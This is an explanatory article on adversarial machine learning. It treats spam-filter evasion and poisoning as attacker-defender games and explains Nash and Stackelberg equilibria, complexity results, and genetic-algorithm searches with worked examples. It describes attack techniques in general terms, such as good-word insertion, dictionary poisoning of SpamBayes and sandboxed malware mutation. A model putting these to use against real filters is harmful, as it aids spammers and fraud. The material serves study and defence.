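# Genetic algorithms for attacker-defender optimisation in machine learning security

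## Attackers, defenders and genetic search

Some machine learning systems, such as spam filters and detectors of malware, bank fraud and network intrusion, face people who want them to fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and ways to withstand them. Researchers in the field often model the problem as a game between an attacker, who manipulates data or inputs, and a defender, who chooses, trains or protects the model. How well each player does depends on what the other does, so neither can choose a good strategy by considering only its own options.

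Standard mathematics can solve simple versions of this game but fails on many realistic ones. For those, researchers often use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and, over many rounds, drops weak ones and recombines and alters the rest.

### A spam filter and its opponent

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts incoming messages into two classes, spam and legitimate. Its designers train it on correctly labelled past messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes SpamBayes, a statistical filter that scores each word in the training mail by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. SpamBayes combines the scores of the words in a new message into one verdict, assuming that the words are independent of each other.

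This only works if future mail resembles past mail. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi point out in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that an active opponent deliberately breaks that assumption. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) lists the usual tricks: spammers misspell the words that give them away, replace them with synonyms, or add "good words" that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Adding good words takes little effort. Lowd and Meek tried it on two types of statistical filter and found that an attacker who got no feedback from the filter could still get half of the currently blocked spam past either one.

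Adding good words is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. The other common type of attack, poisoning, targets the training data. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, divides attacks by the same two stages in its taxonomy and dates the first poisoning of a spam filter to 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless. An attacker can do this by sending mail stuffed with dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on those messages as spam, it gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score, and ordinary messages start to look suspicious.

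Poisoning usually takes more privileges than evasion, which Zhou and colleagues give as the reason evasion has drawn more research. Email is a partial exception, since anyone can send a message that may later enter a training set. Newer filters still face attacks, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tests deliberate perturbations against six neural-network filters on three public collections of email.

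### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A strategy is one complete choice open to a player, such as a specific set of words for the spammer to append, or a specific trained filter and threshold for the defender. A player's payoff is the number that player tries to maximise, and it depends on both players' strategies. If the attacker plays a and the defender plays d, the attacker's payoff is u(a, d). The attacker's best response to d is a strategy a* such that u(a*, d) ≥ u(a, d) for every strategy a available to the attacker. The defender's best response is defined in the same way, with the roles exchanged. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other.

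The spammer's payoff depends on what the delivered messages say as well as how many are delivered. Heavy rewriting gets a message through but can strip out the advertisement. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (2019) includes this trade-off in its model of the attacker. One player's gain is not always the other's loss, because the spammer cares about the appeal of the spam, while the filter's owner also cares about not losing legitimate mail.

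The information available to each player limits what it can compute. An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs to a system and observe the outputs, but knows nothing of its internals and cannot calculate its gradients, which measure how the output changes with each small change in the input. Anyone with an email account has roughly this access to a spam filter, because they can send test messages and check whether they reach the inbox. NIST contrasts this with white-box access, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's architecture, and places a range of "gray-box" cases between the two. Black-box outputs also vary in usefulness, since some systems return a confidence score and others return only a label.

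### Payoffs with several peaks, or without a formula

Suppose the filter is fixed and the spammer chooses only how many lines of harmless text to append, a number x between 0 and 15. An invented payoff for this choice is

u(x) = max(6 − |x − 3|, 10 − 2|x − 12|).

The payoff has two peaks. It is 6 at x = 3, because a few lines dilute the suspicious words. A few more lines only bury the advertisement, and the payoff falls to 2 around x = 7 and 8. It then rises again, because the message passes for a newsletter, and reaches 10 at x = 12, which is the best response. A spammer who starts at 1 and changes x by one line at a time, keeping each improvement, will stop at 3, because the payoff is only 5 on either side. This is a local optimum, better than everything near it but not the best overall. Every start from 0 to 7 ends there.

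Such a landscape is usually called "non-convex" in the literature, whether the player is minimising or maximising. A function is convex if its value at any point between two others never rises above the straight line joining their values, and concave if it never falls below that line. Convexity is the useful property for minimising, and concavity for maximising, because any local peak of a concave payoff is also its highest. The invented payoff is not concave, because halfway between x = 4 and x = 12 the line is at 7.5 and the payoff is 2.

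Real payoffs get this way for understandable reasons. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied an attacker who adds one mislabelled point p to the training data of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. The attacker's payoff is the trained model's loss on a separate set of validation examples:

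L(p) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ fₚ(xₖ)).

Here xₖ is a validation example, yₖ is its true class (+1 or −1), and fₚ is the output of the machine after training with p included. The difficulty is that moving p changes the whole fitted model, so computing each new value of L requires solving a new training problem, and the resulting surface is non-convex. The researchers drew this surface for a two-dimensional toy problem by training a machine for each point on the plane.

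They did not need a genetic algorithm because the solution of a support vector machine changes smoothly as p moves, which let them compute a gradient and follow it to a good local maximum. In the runs they display on handwritten digits, one crafted image among about a hundred raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The procedure does not rule out a better image.

Attackers trying to evade a detector face the same problem. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) uses gradient descent to lower a detector's suspicion score, while limiting how far the sample can move from the original. The descent can stop in a flat region where the detector still flags the sample. To counter this, the paper adds a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones, but this requires more changes to the sample.

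Both methods rely on slopes. A spammer who learns only whether a message arrived has no slope to follow, because most small edits don't change the result. In other cases, the payoff is measured by running a system. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, note that a single evaluation may take a query to a model, a call to a judge or a full run in a simulated environment. One malware system in their survey, AIMED, alters Windows programs and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that they still function. No formula describes that check, but the evaluation still produces a score that a genetic algorithm can use.

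### The genetic algorithm, step by step

A genetic algorithm first needs an encoding, which represents a strategy as a list of values. A choice of good words could be a string of bits, one per word, with 1 for "append it" and 0 for "leave it out". A poisoned image could be a list of pixel brightnesses. The program then creates an initial population, usually at random and spread as evenly as possible over the options. Designers sometimes include known good solutions, although Eiben and Schoenauer warn in *Evolutionary Computing* that a wrong bias is worse than none.

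Next the program computes each candidate's fitness, the score it uses to choose among them. For an attacker facing a fixed filter, fitness can simply be the payoff. Eiben and Schoenauer put this step at 99% of the total computation in most real problems. A population of 100 over 200 generations requires 20,000 evaluations, and if each one retrains a model for a minute, the search takes about two weeks. If each evaluation is a query to someone else's system, the search is also conspicuous. By comparison, NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

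Selection decides which candidates become parents. In a tournament, the program draws a small group at random and makes the fittest member a parent. The group typically has three or four candidates, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms* (Corne and Lones, 2018). An older method, the roulette wheel, gives each candidate a chance proportional to its fitness, but a single outstanding candidate can then take over the population within a few rounds.

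Crossover mixes two parents. One-point crossover cuts both at one position and swaps the tails, while two-point crossover swaps the values between two random positions. The aim is for some child to inherit the good parts of both parents, which assumes that their fitness comes from particular parts. Whether this works depends on the problem and the encoding. Mutation changes each value with a small probability, commonly 4–8%. It brings back options that selection has removed, but too much of it turns the search into a random walk. Eiben and Schoenauer consider mutation alone sufficient in some cases.

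The children then replace some or all of the old population. With elitism, the program carries the best candidate over unchanged, so the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next, provided the same candidate always gets the same score. If training or testing involves chance, the surviving candidate may only have scored well by luck. The loop ends when it has used up a fixed budget, or when the best fitness has not improved for a set time. Neither stopping rule checks whether a better strategy exists, so the attacker may not have found a best response even when the search has stopped improving.

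A common failure in genetic search is premature convergence, in which the candidates cluster in a small region while better ones lie elsewhere. Results also depend heavily on chance, so Eiben and Schoenauer call the result of a single run meaningless and say that a typical analysis averages over more than 15 independent runs.

### One generation by hand

The x in the spammer's payoff can be encoded as four bits, so that 0 is 0000 and 15 is 1111. If the random initial population is 2 (0010), 6 (0110), 9 (1001) and 14 (1110), the payoffs are 5, 3, 4 and 6, with a mean of 4.5.

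Elitism keeps 14, which leaves three places to fill. Each tournament has two entrants to keep the sums short. In the first, 14 beats 2, and in the second, 9 beats 6, so the parents are 1110 and 1001. A cut after the second bit gives the children 1101 and 1010, which are 13 and 10. Two more tournaments pick 2 over 9 and 14 over 6. A cut after the first bit of 0010 and 1110 gives 0110 as the first child, which fills the last place. The three children have twelve bits in total, so a mutation rate of 8% flips about one. If the mutation flips the third bit of 0110, that child becomes 0100, or 4.

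| New candidate | Bits | Origin | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1110 | kept by elitism | 6 |
| 13 | 1101 | crossover of 14 and 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 1010 | crossover of 14 and 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0100 | crossover of 2 and 14, then mutation | 5 |

The mean has risen to 6.25 and the best payoff to 8. The weakest member is still useful. If 13 (1101) and 4 (0100) become parents in the next round and the cut falls after the third bit, they produce 12 (1100), the best response. Other draws would have given worse results.

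The example also shows how much the search depends on the encoding. The spammer who moved one line at a time could not leave x = 3, but flipping the first bit of 3 (0011) gives 11 (1011), which scores 8 and lies on the higher hill. However, 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) are only one line of text apart but differ in all four bits. The spammer could try all sixteen options, but nobody could try every possible digit image in the poisoning experiment, where each image has 784 pixels.

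### Related searches, and a different field with a similar name

Genetic algorithms are a type of evolutionary search. Corne and Lones describe the main types, which differ mostly in how they produce new candidates. Evolution strategies change every value of a candidate at each mutation and adjust the size of those changes during the search. Differential evolution scales the difference between two candidates and adds it to a third, so its steps shrink automatically as the candidates become more similar. Genetic programming evolves trees, usually representing computer programs or mathematical expressions, instead of lists of values.

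Evolutionary game theory differs from genetic search, though their shared vocabulary causes confusion. It models how strategies spread through a population when successful ones multiply or are imitated. Its best-known equation, the replicator equation, is dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where pᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff to that strategy, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. For example, if spammers who misspell words do better than the average spammer, misspelling becomes more common. Applied this way, the equation is an empirical claim that data on spammers could show to be wrong.

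A genetic algorithm is a solver whose population is a list of trial answers in a computer's memory. The designer can change the mutation rate or the tournament size freely, because only the quality of the resulting strategy matters. This holds even when attackers and defenders evolve in two populations and each candidate's fitness depends on its current opponents.

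## What counts as a solution to the game

The spammer who chose how many harmless lines to append faced a fixed filter, so the best strategy was the one with the highest payoff. When the filter's owner can change strategy too, game theory has several definitions of a solution, and they can give different answers for the same two players. Which one applies depends mostly on who must commit first and what the other player sees before replying.

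### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a defender has two detectors, A and B, and can run only one of them on each message. The attacker can write a message that evades A or one that evades B. Neither trick works every time, and the detection rates are:

| | Attacker evades A | Attacker evades B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Defender runs B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The defender's payoff, v, is the detection rate, and the attacker's payoff, u, is −v. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

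The attacker does best by evading whichever of A or B the defender uses, and the defender does best by using the one that the message does not evade. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching, so no pair of fixed choices (pure strategies) is a Nash equilibrium.

With pure strategies, the result depends on who sees what. If the attacker sees the detector before writing the message, the defender should pick the detector with the better worst case. That is B, with a worst case of 0.3 against 0.2 for A. This is the defender's maximin strategy, and its value is

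max_d min_a v(a, d) = 0.3.

If the defender sees the message first, the attacker does best by evading A, which holds the detection rate to 0.8 instead of 0.9. So min_a max_d v(a, d) = 0.8, and the detection rate differs by 0.5 depending on which player sees the other's choice before choosing.

### Mixing closes the gap

The defender can also choose between A and B at random. If the defender runs A with probability p, a message that evades A is caught at a rate of 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, and a message that evades B at a rate of 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. The attacker will pick the attack with the lower rate. Raising p lowers one rate and raises the other, so the defender does best when the two are equal, at p = 5/12, with a detection rate of 0.55 against either attack.

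The same sum works from the attacker's side. If the attacker evades A with probability q, detector A catches 0.9 − 0.7q and detector B catches 0.3 + 0.5q. These are equal at q = 1/2, and the rate is again 0.55. Neither player can now do better by switching alone, so these two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium:

u(a*, d*) ≥ u(a, d*) for every a, and v(a*, d*) ≥ v(a*, d) for every d,

where a and d can be mixed strategies and the payoffs are averages over the random draws.

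Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing makes the maximin and minimax values equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, so it no longer matters who commits first. But the defender must keep the draw hidden, because an attacker who finds out which detector will handle the next message will evade that one, and the detection rate will fall back to 0.3 or lower.

### When neither player sees the other's choice

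Nash equilibrium suits games where each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) analyse such a game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour, earns a reward that depends on that pattern, and incurs a fixed penalty if the classifier flags it. The attacker keeps the reward even when caught, just as the owner of a malicious app keeps the money it made before the app store removed it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, but also incurs a penalty for false alarms on normal users.

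The payoffs no longer sum to zero, but Dritsoula and colleagues show that the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. The false-alarm cost depends only on the classifier, so counting it as a gain for the attacker would not change which attack is best. They can therefore compute all the equilibria exactly. The defender has to randomise, but needs to do so only among simple classifiers that flag any pattern whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold. The attacker roughly copies normal users' behaviour, but uses only the most profitable patterns.

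Some games have an equilibrium without mixing. In Pal and Vidal (2020), *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, both players add a small shift to an image, and the attacker wins if the classifier's label changes. The defender does not know the original image, so it must use the same shift for every image or draw one at random. If the boundary between the classes is flat near every image, pushing the image straight towards the boundary is the best response to any defence. The best response to that attack is the shift that protects the largest share of images, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

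One attack is best whatever the defender does, so the defender gains nothing by hiding its choice, and a single fixed shift does as well as a random one. Neither attack on the two detectors is best against every defence. Pal and Vidal tested an approximation of the defence on pairs of handwritten digits. It raised accuracy under the equilibrium attack from 53.3% to 71.2%, measured using the same flat-boundary model. The proof does not cover images close to a bend in the boundary.

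### When one player commits first

In many security problems one player does see the other's choice. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes this case. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and plays a best response. If the defender leads, it chooses d to maximise

v(a(d), d), where a(d) is the attacker's best response to d.

The defender usually leads in evasion attacks. A spam filter is already running when the spammer starts testing messages against it, and Zhou and colleagues also describe antivirus software as moving first. Leading is an advantage because the leader can shape the follower's costs, for example by relying on features that malware authors cannot change without breaking their program. In poisoning attacks the attacker leads, because the poisoned data is in place before the model trains on it. Some models of evasion also put the attacker first. Zhou and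 colleagues cite one by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton in which the classifier's owner picks which attributes to use after observing the attacks.

Maximin is the cautious choice for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's aims, and in a zero-sum game it gives the same answer as leading. In other games it can be too cautious. In experiments that Zhou and colleagues describe, classifiers trained against an attacker who could move data anywhere lost accuracy when the real attacks were mild, while those trained against an attacker who avoids self-defeating changes did well against both mild and severe attacks.

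Commitment can also help the leader. Suppose that evading detector B costs the attacker 0.2, because the rewriting removes part of the advertisement, and that nothing changes for the defender. The attacker now prefers to evade A whenever

0.8 − 0.6p < (0.3 + 0.6p) + 0.2,

which means whenever p is above 0.25. In the Nash equilibrium the defender runs A a quarter of the time, the attacker still mixes evenly, and the detection rate is still 0.55. But a defender who publicly commits to running A just over a quarter of the time makes evading A the better option for the attacker. Detector B, which is good at catching those messages, is running nearly three quarters of the time, and the detection rate is almost 0.65.

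This only works if the commitment is credible. If the defender were free to change its mind and expected messages that evade A, it would run B every time. The attacker would foresee that and evade B.

### How the follower breaks ties

At exactly p = 0.25 the attacker is indifferent between the two attacks, but the defender is not. The detection rate is 0.65 if the attacker evades A and 0.45 if the attacker evades B. The definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium has to settle which one happens. Write BR(d) for the set of all the attacker's best responses to d. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the defender solves

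max_d max_{a ∈ BR(d)} v(a, d).

In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the inner max becomes a min:

max_d min_{a ∈ BR(d)} v(a, d).

Assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is nearly harmless in this game, because the defender can break the tie itself by running A slightly more often. At p = 0.26 the attacker strictly prefers to evade A, and the detection rate is 0.644. If ties go against the defender, it can get as close to 0.65 as it likes but never reach it, so the game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium but no weak one.

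No choice of p will break other ties. For example, two wordings of a scam may earn the attacker the same amount against every detector, while one does more harm to the people who receive it. The defender then has to decide which wording to assume the attacker will use.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) take the pessimistic view in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. "Pessimistic" is the term for weak tie-breaking in bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another. They argue that optimism can make sense for poisoning, where the follower is a learner whose objective is not adversarial, but makes less sense for evasion, where the follower is the attacker.

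Brückner and Scheffer had earlier avoided the question by giving the attacker a penalty that grows with the square of each change to the data. With a convex loss, this penalty ensures that the attacker has a single best response, so there are no ties. Benfield and colleagues dropped this assumption and report more accurate predictions on later spam and fake reviews. They also changed how the model represents the attacker's data, so the gain may not come from how they handle ties.

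### Approximate equilibria and exploitability

A numerical search rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Exploitability adds the two possible gains together:

E(a, d) = [max_a′ u(a′, d) − u(a, d)] + [max_d′ v(a, d′) − v(a, d)].

It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In a zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel, which leaves

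E(a, d) = max_d′ v(a, d′) − min_a′ v(a′, d).

Suppose that both players in the original two-detector game choose between their two options with equal probability. The average detection rate is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3)/4 = 0.55. The defender cannot improve on this by changing strategy, because each detector catches 55% of messages from an attacker who mixes evenly. The attacker can lower the rate to 0.5 by always sending messages that evade A, since an even mix of detectors catches 50% of those and 60% of messages that evade B. The attacker's gain is therefore 0.05 and the defender's is zero, so the exploitability is 0.05.

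The coin-tossing pair has the same detection rate as the equilibrium, so its weakness shows up only when the attacker's alternatives are tested. Here that takes four sums, because some pure strategy is always among the best responses to a mixed one. If the strategies are images or trained networks, finding each maximum in the formula is a hard search problem.

### Games with no pure equilibrium, and local substitutes

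Many attacker-defender games have continuous choices, such as a threshold or the weights of a network. If each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, and the sets of options are convex, closed and bounded, a zero-sum game of this type always has a pure equilibrium. Non-convex payoffs remove the guarantee. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a simple example:

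min_x max_y (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1.

Here x can be read as the place a defender guards and y as the place an attacker hits. The defender wants to be close to the attacker, so the best x is y itself. The attacker wants to be far away, so the best y is whichever end of the line is farther from x. No choice of x and y satisfies both conditions. The theorem does not apply because it requires the payoff to curve downwards in the maximising player's variable, and here the payoff curves upwards in y.

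A Stackelberg equilibrium still exists, in which the defender commits first, stands at 1/2 and loses 1/4. A mixed equilibrium also exists, with the defender at 1/2 and the attacker choosing either end with equal probability. Any game with continuous payoffs and closed, bounded strategy sets has a mixed equilibrium, but it may require a distribution over infinitely many strategies.

Even when a global solution exists, it can be impractical to find, so researchers look for local ones. In a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by a small move. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) shows that some smooth payoffs don't have even a local Nash equilibrium. One example is sin(x + y). Wherever its slope is zero, the payoff is either at a crest, where the minimising player can gain by moving, or in a trough, where the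 maximising player can.

Jin and colleagues also object that a Nash equilibrium, local or global, assumes simultaneous choices. In adversarial training, for example, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker then picks the perturbation. They propose a local minimax point, which is a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader x minimises f and the follower y maximises it. A point (x*, y*) qualifies if, for every small enough distance δ and all x and y within δ of it,

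f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max_y′ f(x, y′),

where y′ ranges over points within h(δ) of y*, and h(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ. The left-hand inequality means that the follower is at a local best response. The right-hand one means that the leader cannot gain from a small move once the follower has had a chance to adjust.

One of their examples is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). This is not a local Nash equilibrium, because if y stayed at 0, the leader could lower the payoff to −x² by moving x in either direction. But the follower would respond with y = 2.5x, making the payoff 5.25x². This is worse for the leader than staying at 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

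Jin and colleagues prove that local minimax points may not exist, and that a global solution need not be a local minimax point. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, a global minimum is always a local one too. One example is f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The leader's best choice is x = 0, where the follower is indifferent between y = π and y = −π. The follower replies near π if x is slightly positive and near −π if x is slightly negative, and the payoff rises in both cases. Yet at (0, π) the slope in x is not zero, so a method that follows slopes will move away from the correct answer.

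### How hard these solutions are to compute

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in that size. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

Small games like the one in the table above are easy to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) studied how to compute the best mixed strategy to commit to. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) later extended the question to leaders who can also promise payments. For two players with a known payoff table, the method considers each of the follower's strategies in turn and finds the leader's best mix among those that make that strategy a best response. Each step is a linear program, which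 computers solve efficiently. In the two-detector game with the added cost, the program for "evade A" requires p ≥ 0.25 and returns 0.65, and the program for "evade B" requires p ≤ 0.25 and returns 0.45. The defender chooses the mix with the higher value, which gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The problem becomes NP-hard with a third player, or when the leader does not know which of several types of attacker it faces. "Efficient" here means relative to the size of the table, and a table with a row for every possible image would not fit in any computer.

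Nash equilibria are harder to compute than optimal commitments when the game is not zero-sum. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. A mixed equilibrium always exists in a finite game, so the only difficulty is finding it. The model problem for PPAD is to find the end of a path in a huge network, given one starting point. The path must end somewhere, but the only known general way to find an end may be to follow an exponentially long route. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for the hardest problems in PPAD or proved that none exists. Zero-sum games with a payoff table avoid this difficulty because a linear program solves them.

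For continuous zero-sum games with non-convex payoffs, Daskalakis and colleagues call a point an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. When δ is comparable to the size of the strategy set, such a point may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard. When δ is below √(2ε/L), where L limits how quickly the slope of the payoff can change, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

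Their proof of hardness needed joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's. With such constraints, *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs, which the two-detector game has in p and q. Attackers and defenders usually choose independently, though, and that case stayed open until Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved it PPAD-hard too in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) extended this to quadratic payoffs in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*.

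Those results assume that the solver has access to the payoff's formula or program. If it can only query the payoff, the limits hold without any unproven assumption about PPAD. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that any algorithm which evaluates the payoff and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, d, even to find a point where neither player's slope offers a worthwhile improvement. The bound applies when the required precision, ε, tightens polynomially with d, and the question is still open for fixed ε. By contrast, one player minimising alone can reach a comparable point in a number of queries proportional to 1/ε².

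Even games with one variable per player have limits on how quickly they can be solved. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that deterministic algorithms need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an ε-approximate resting point of gradient descent-ascent, the method in which each player follows its own slope. That is manageable for most purposes, but it rules out deterministic methods whose query count grows only with the number of correct digits. The paper also proves that when the algorithm has access to the game's formula, the problem is hard for CLS, a class contained in PPAD that also has no known efficient algorithm.

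These limits also apply to genetic algorithms, which ignore gradients and so have less information than the exponential query bound allows. No solver can guarantee a good answer on every non-convex game within a reasonable budget. However, the theorems concern worst cases constructed to be difficult, and a particular spam filter may be much easier. The theorems don't estimate how often a search will succeed on real systems.

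A candidate solution can be checked after the search by measuring its exploitability. In a non-convex game, computing this exactly means solving two more non-convex problems, one for each player's best response. If a second search finds an attack that gains 0.05, the exploitability is at least 0.05. If it finds nothing, a better attack may still exist. Measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound on the true value, and a weak search for best responses makes a pair of strategies look closer to equilibrium than it is.

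## Searching the first mover's options while computing the reply

When the attacker is the Stackelberg leader, a strategy s is worth

W(s) = u(s, w(s))

to the attacker, where w(s) is the defender's best response to s. Nested search looks for the s with the highest W, using two loops. The inner loop computes the reply w(s) to a given s, and the outer loop searches over s, using W(s) as the fitness.

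Economists used genetic algorithms for the outer loop well before anyone applied them to spam. In *Off-Line Computation of Stackelberg Solutions with the Genetic Algorithm*, Vallee and Basar (1999) tried one on repeated games, including a "fish war" game, and found that a mutation probability that itself evolves worked better than a fixed one.

The method needs a lot of computation because each fitness evaluation runs an inner loop that solves a separate optimisation problem. The replies also have to be accurate. If the inner loop misses the defender's best response to some s, the attacker's payoff there may be overestimated, and selection will then favour that s.

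### A spammer who moves before the filter

Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, applied nested search to spam filtering. In their model, the spammer moves first and the filter responds. This reverses the usual order for evasion, but it suits a filter whose owner retrains it on mail that has already arrived.

In the simplest version, each message has a single score. Spam scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and legitimate scores follow one with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. The filter blocks every message scoring below a boundary w, which starts halfway between the means, at 5.5. The spammer's strategy is a shift s, which moves the mean spam score to 1 + s. A shift of 9 makes spam and legitimate mail indistinguishable by score.

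The spammer's payoff is

u(s, w) = 1 − Φ((w − 1 − s)/2) − αs²/4,

and the payoff of the filter's owner is

v(s, w) = 2Φ((w − 1 − s)/2) − 2Φ((w − 10)/2) − β(w − 5.5)².

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so the first part of u, 1 − Φ((w − 1 − s)/2), is the share of spam that gets through. The term αs²/4 is a penalty for disguise, since heavily altered spam sells less. The first two terms of v add up the rates of correct decisions in the two classes and subtract the rates of mistakes, which gives 2 for a perfect filter. The last term penalises the owner for moving the boundary away from 5.5. The researchers choose the weights α and β.

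The game is not zero-sum, since each side bears a cost that the other ignores.

### The algorithm and its stopping rule

The genetic algorithm searches over shifts only. Its loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a population of shifts at random.
2. For each shift s, find the boundary w(s) that maximises v(s, w).
3. Score each shift by the spammer's payoff at that pair, u(s, w(s)).
4. If the best score is no higher than in the previous generation, stop and return the best shift with its boundary.
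5. Otherwise, produce a new generation by selection, crossover and mutation, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is unusually strict because it ends the run at the first generation without an improvement, and a population can go several generations before a useful mutation appears. If each new generation has a 20% chance of containing a mutation that leads off a local optimum, the algorithm will stop before finding one four times out of five.

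Naeimi Sadigh, Hashemi and Hamzeh (2011), in *Spam Detection by Stackelberg Game*, replaced the genetic algorithm with an evolution strategy on nearly the same game. Their version starts with k shifts drawn evenly from the interval between the two means and mutates them with normally distributed noise. The best offspring make up a little over half of the next generation, and the algorithm picks the rest at random, which keeps some variety. The number of iterations is fixed at ten times the population size, so a single bad generation can't end the run.

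### What the searches reported

Liu and Chawla report an equilibrium at a shift of 1.652 when α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, with a payoff of 0.0217 for the spammer. When both weights are 0.01, they report a payoff of 0.0175. Taken at face value, these results favour the defender, because a filter that keeps adapting leaves the spammer with almost no payoff.

Naeimi Sadigh and colleagues also tested the method on real spam, using 20 features of the mail that one person received over six months. They computed an equilibrium boundary for each feature, classified each message by a vote across the features, and reported monthly results for the genetic algorithm and their own evolution strategy. With the genetic algorithm's boundaries, the filter caught 92.6% of the spam in January but only 50.8% in April, and it correctly passed 87.3% to 95.7% of legitimate mail, depending on the month. The evolution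 strategy caught 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points more spam.

Such accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether either search found an equilibrium. A boundary can classify last year's mail well even if it is not the reply to the spammer's best shift, and the people who wrote that mail may not have been maximising the payoff in the model.

Naeimi Sadigh and colleagues also compare the payoffs that the two searches found for the spammer. They judge the search with the lower payoff to be better because the filter is then harder to fool. This is backwards, because the spammer is the leader and is maximising W. If both searches compute the filter's replies correctly, the one that returns a lower W has found a worse shift for the spammer, and a defender who relied on it would underestimate the threat.

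### Recalculating the first row

Both payoffs have explicit formulas, so readers can check the published equilibria with a table of the normal distribution. The recalculated figures below are not from Liu and Chawla.

The first step is the filter's reply. At the best boundary, a small move in either direction gains nothing, so the slope of v in w is zero:

φ((w − 1 − s)/2) − φ((w − 10)/2) = 2β(w − 5.5),

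where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The left side is the benefit of raising the boundary slightly, which blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. The right side is the extra cost of moving it.

For the published shift of 1.652, with β = 0.1, the solution is w = 5.83. About 5.6% of spam gets past that boundary, and the penalty for the disguise is 0.05 × 1.652²/4 = 0.034. Subtracting the penalty from the spam fraction gives 0.0217, the published payoff. So the formulas match the ones behind the table, and the inner loop found the right reply at this shift.

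The outer loop did not. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the full range of shifts gives:

| Shift s | Best boundary w(s) | Spam delivered | Cost of disguise | Spammer's payoff W(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 1.2% | 0 | 0.0122 |
| 1.652 (published) | 5.83 | 5.6% | 0.034 | 0.0217 |
| 3.25 | 6.31 | 15.2% | 0.132 | 0.0195 |
| 5 | 6.79 | 34.6% | 0.313 | 0.0334 |
| 6 | 6.89 | 52.1% | 0.450 | 0.0711 |
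| 7.5 | 6.20 | 87.5% | 0.703 | 0.1716 |
| 9 | 5.50 | 98.8% | 1.013 | −0.0247 |

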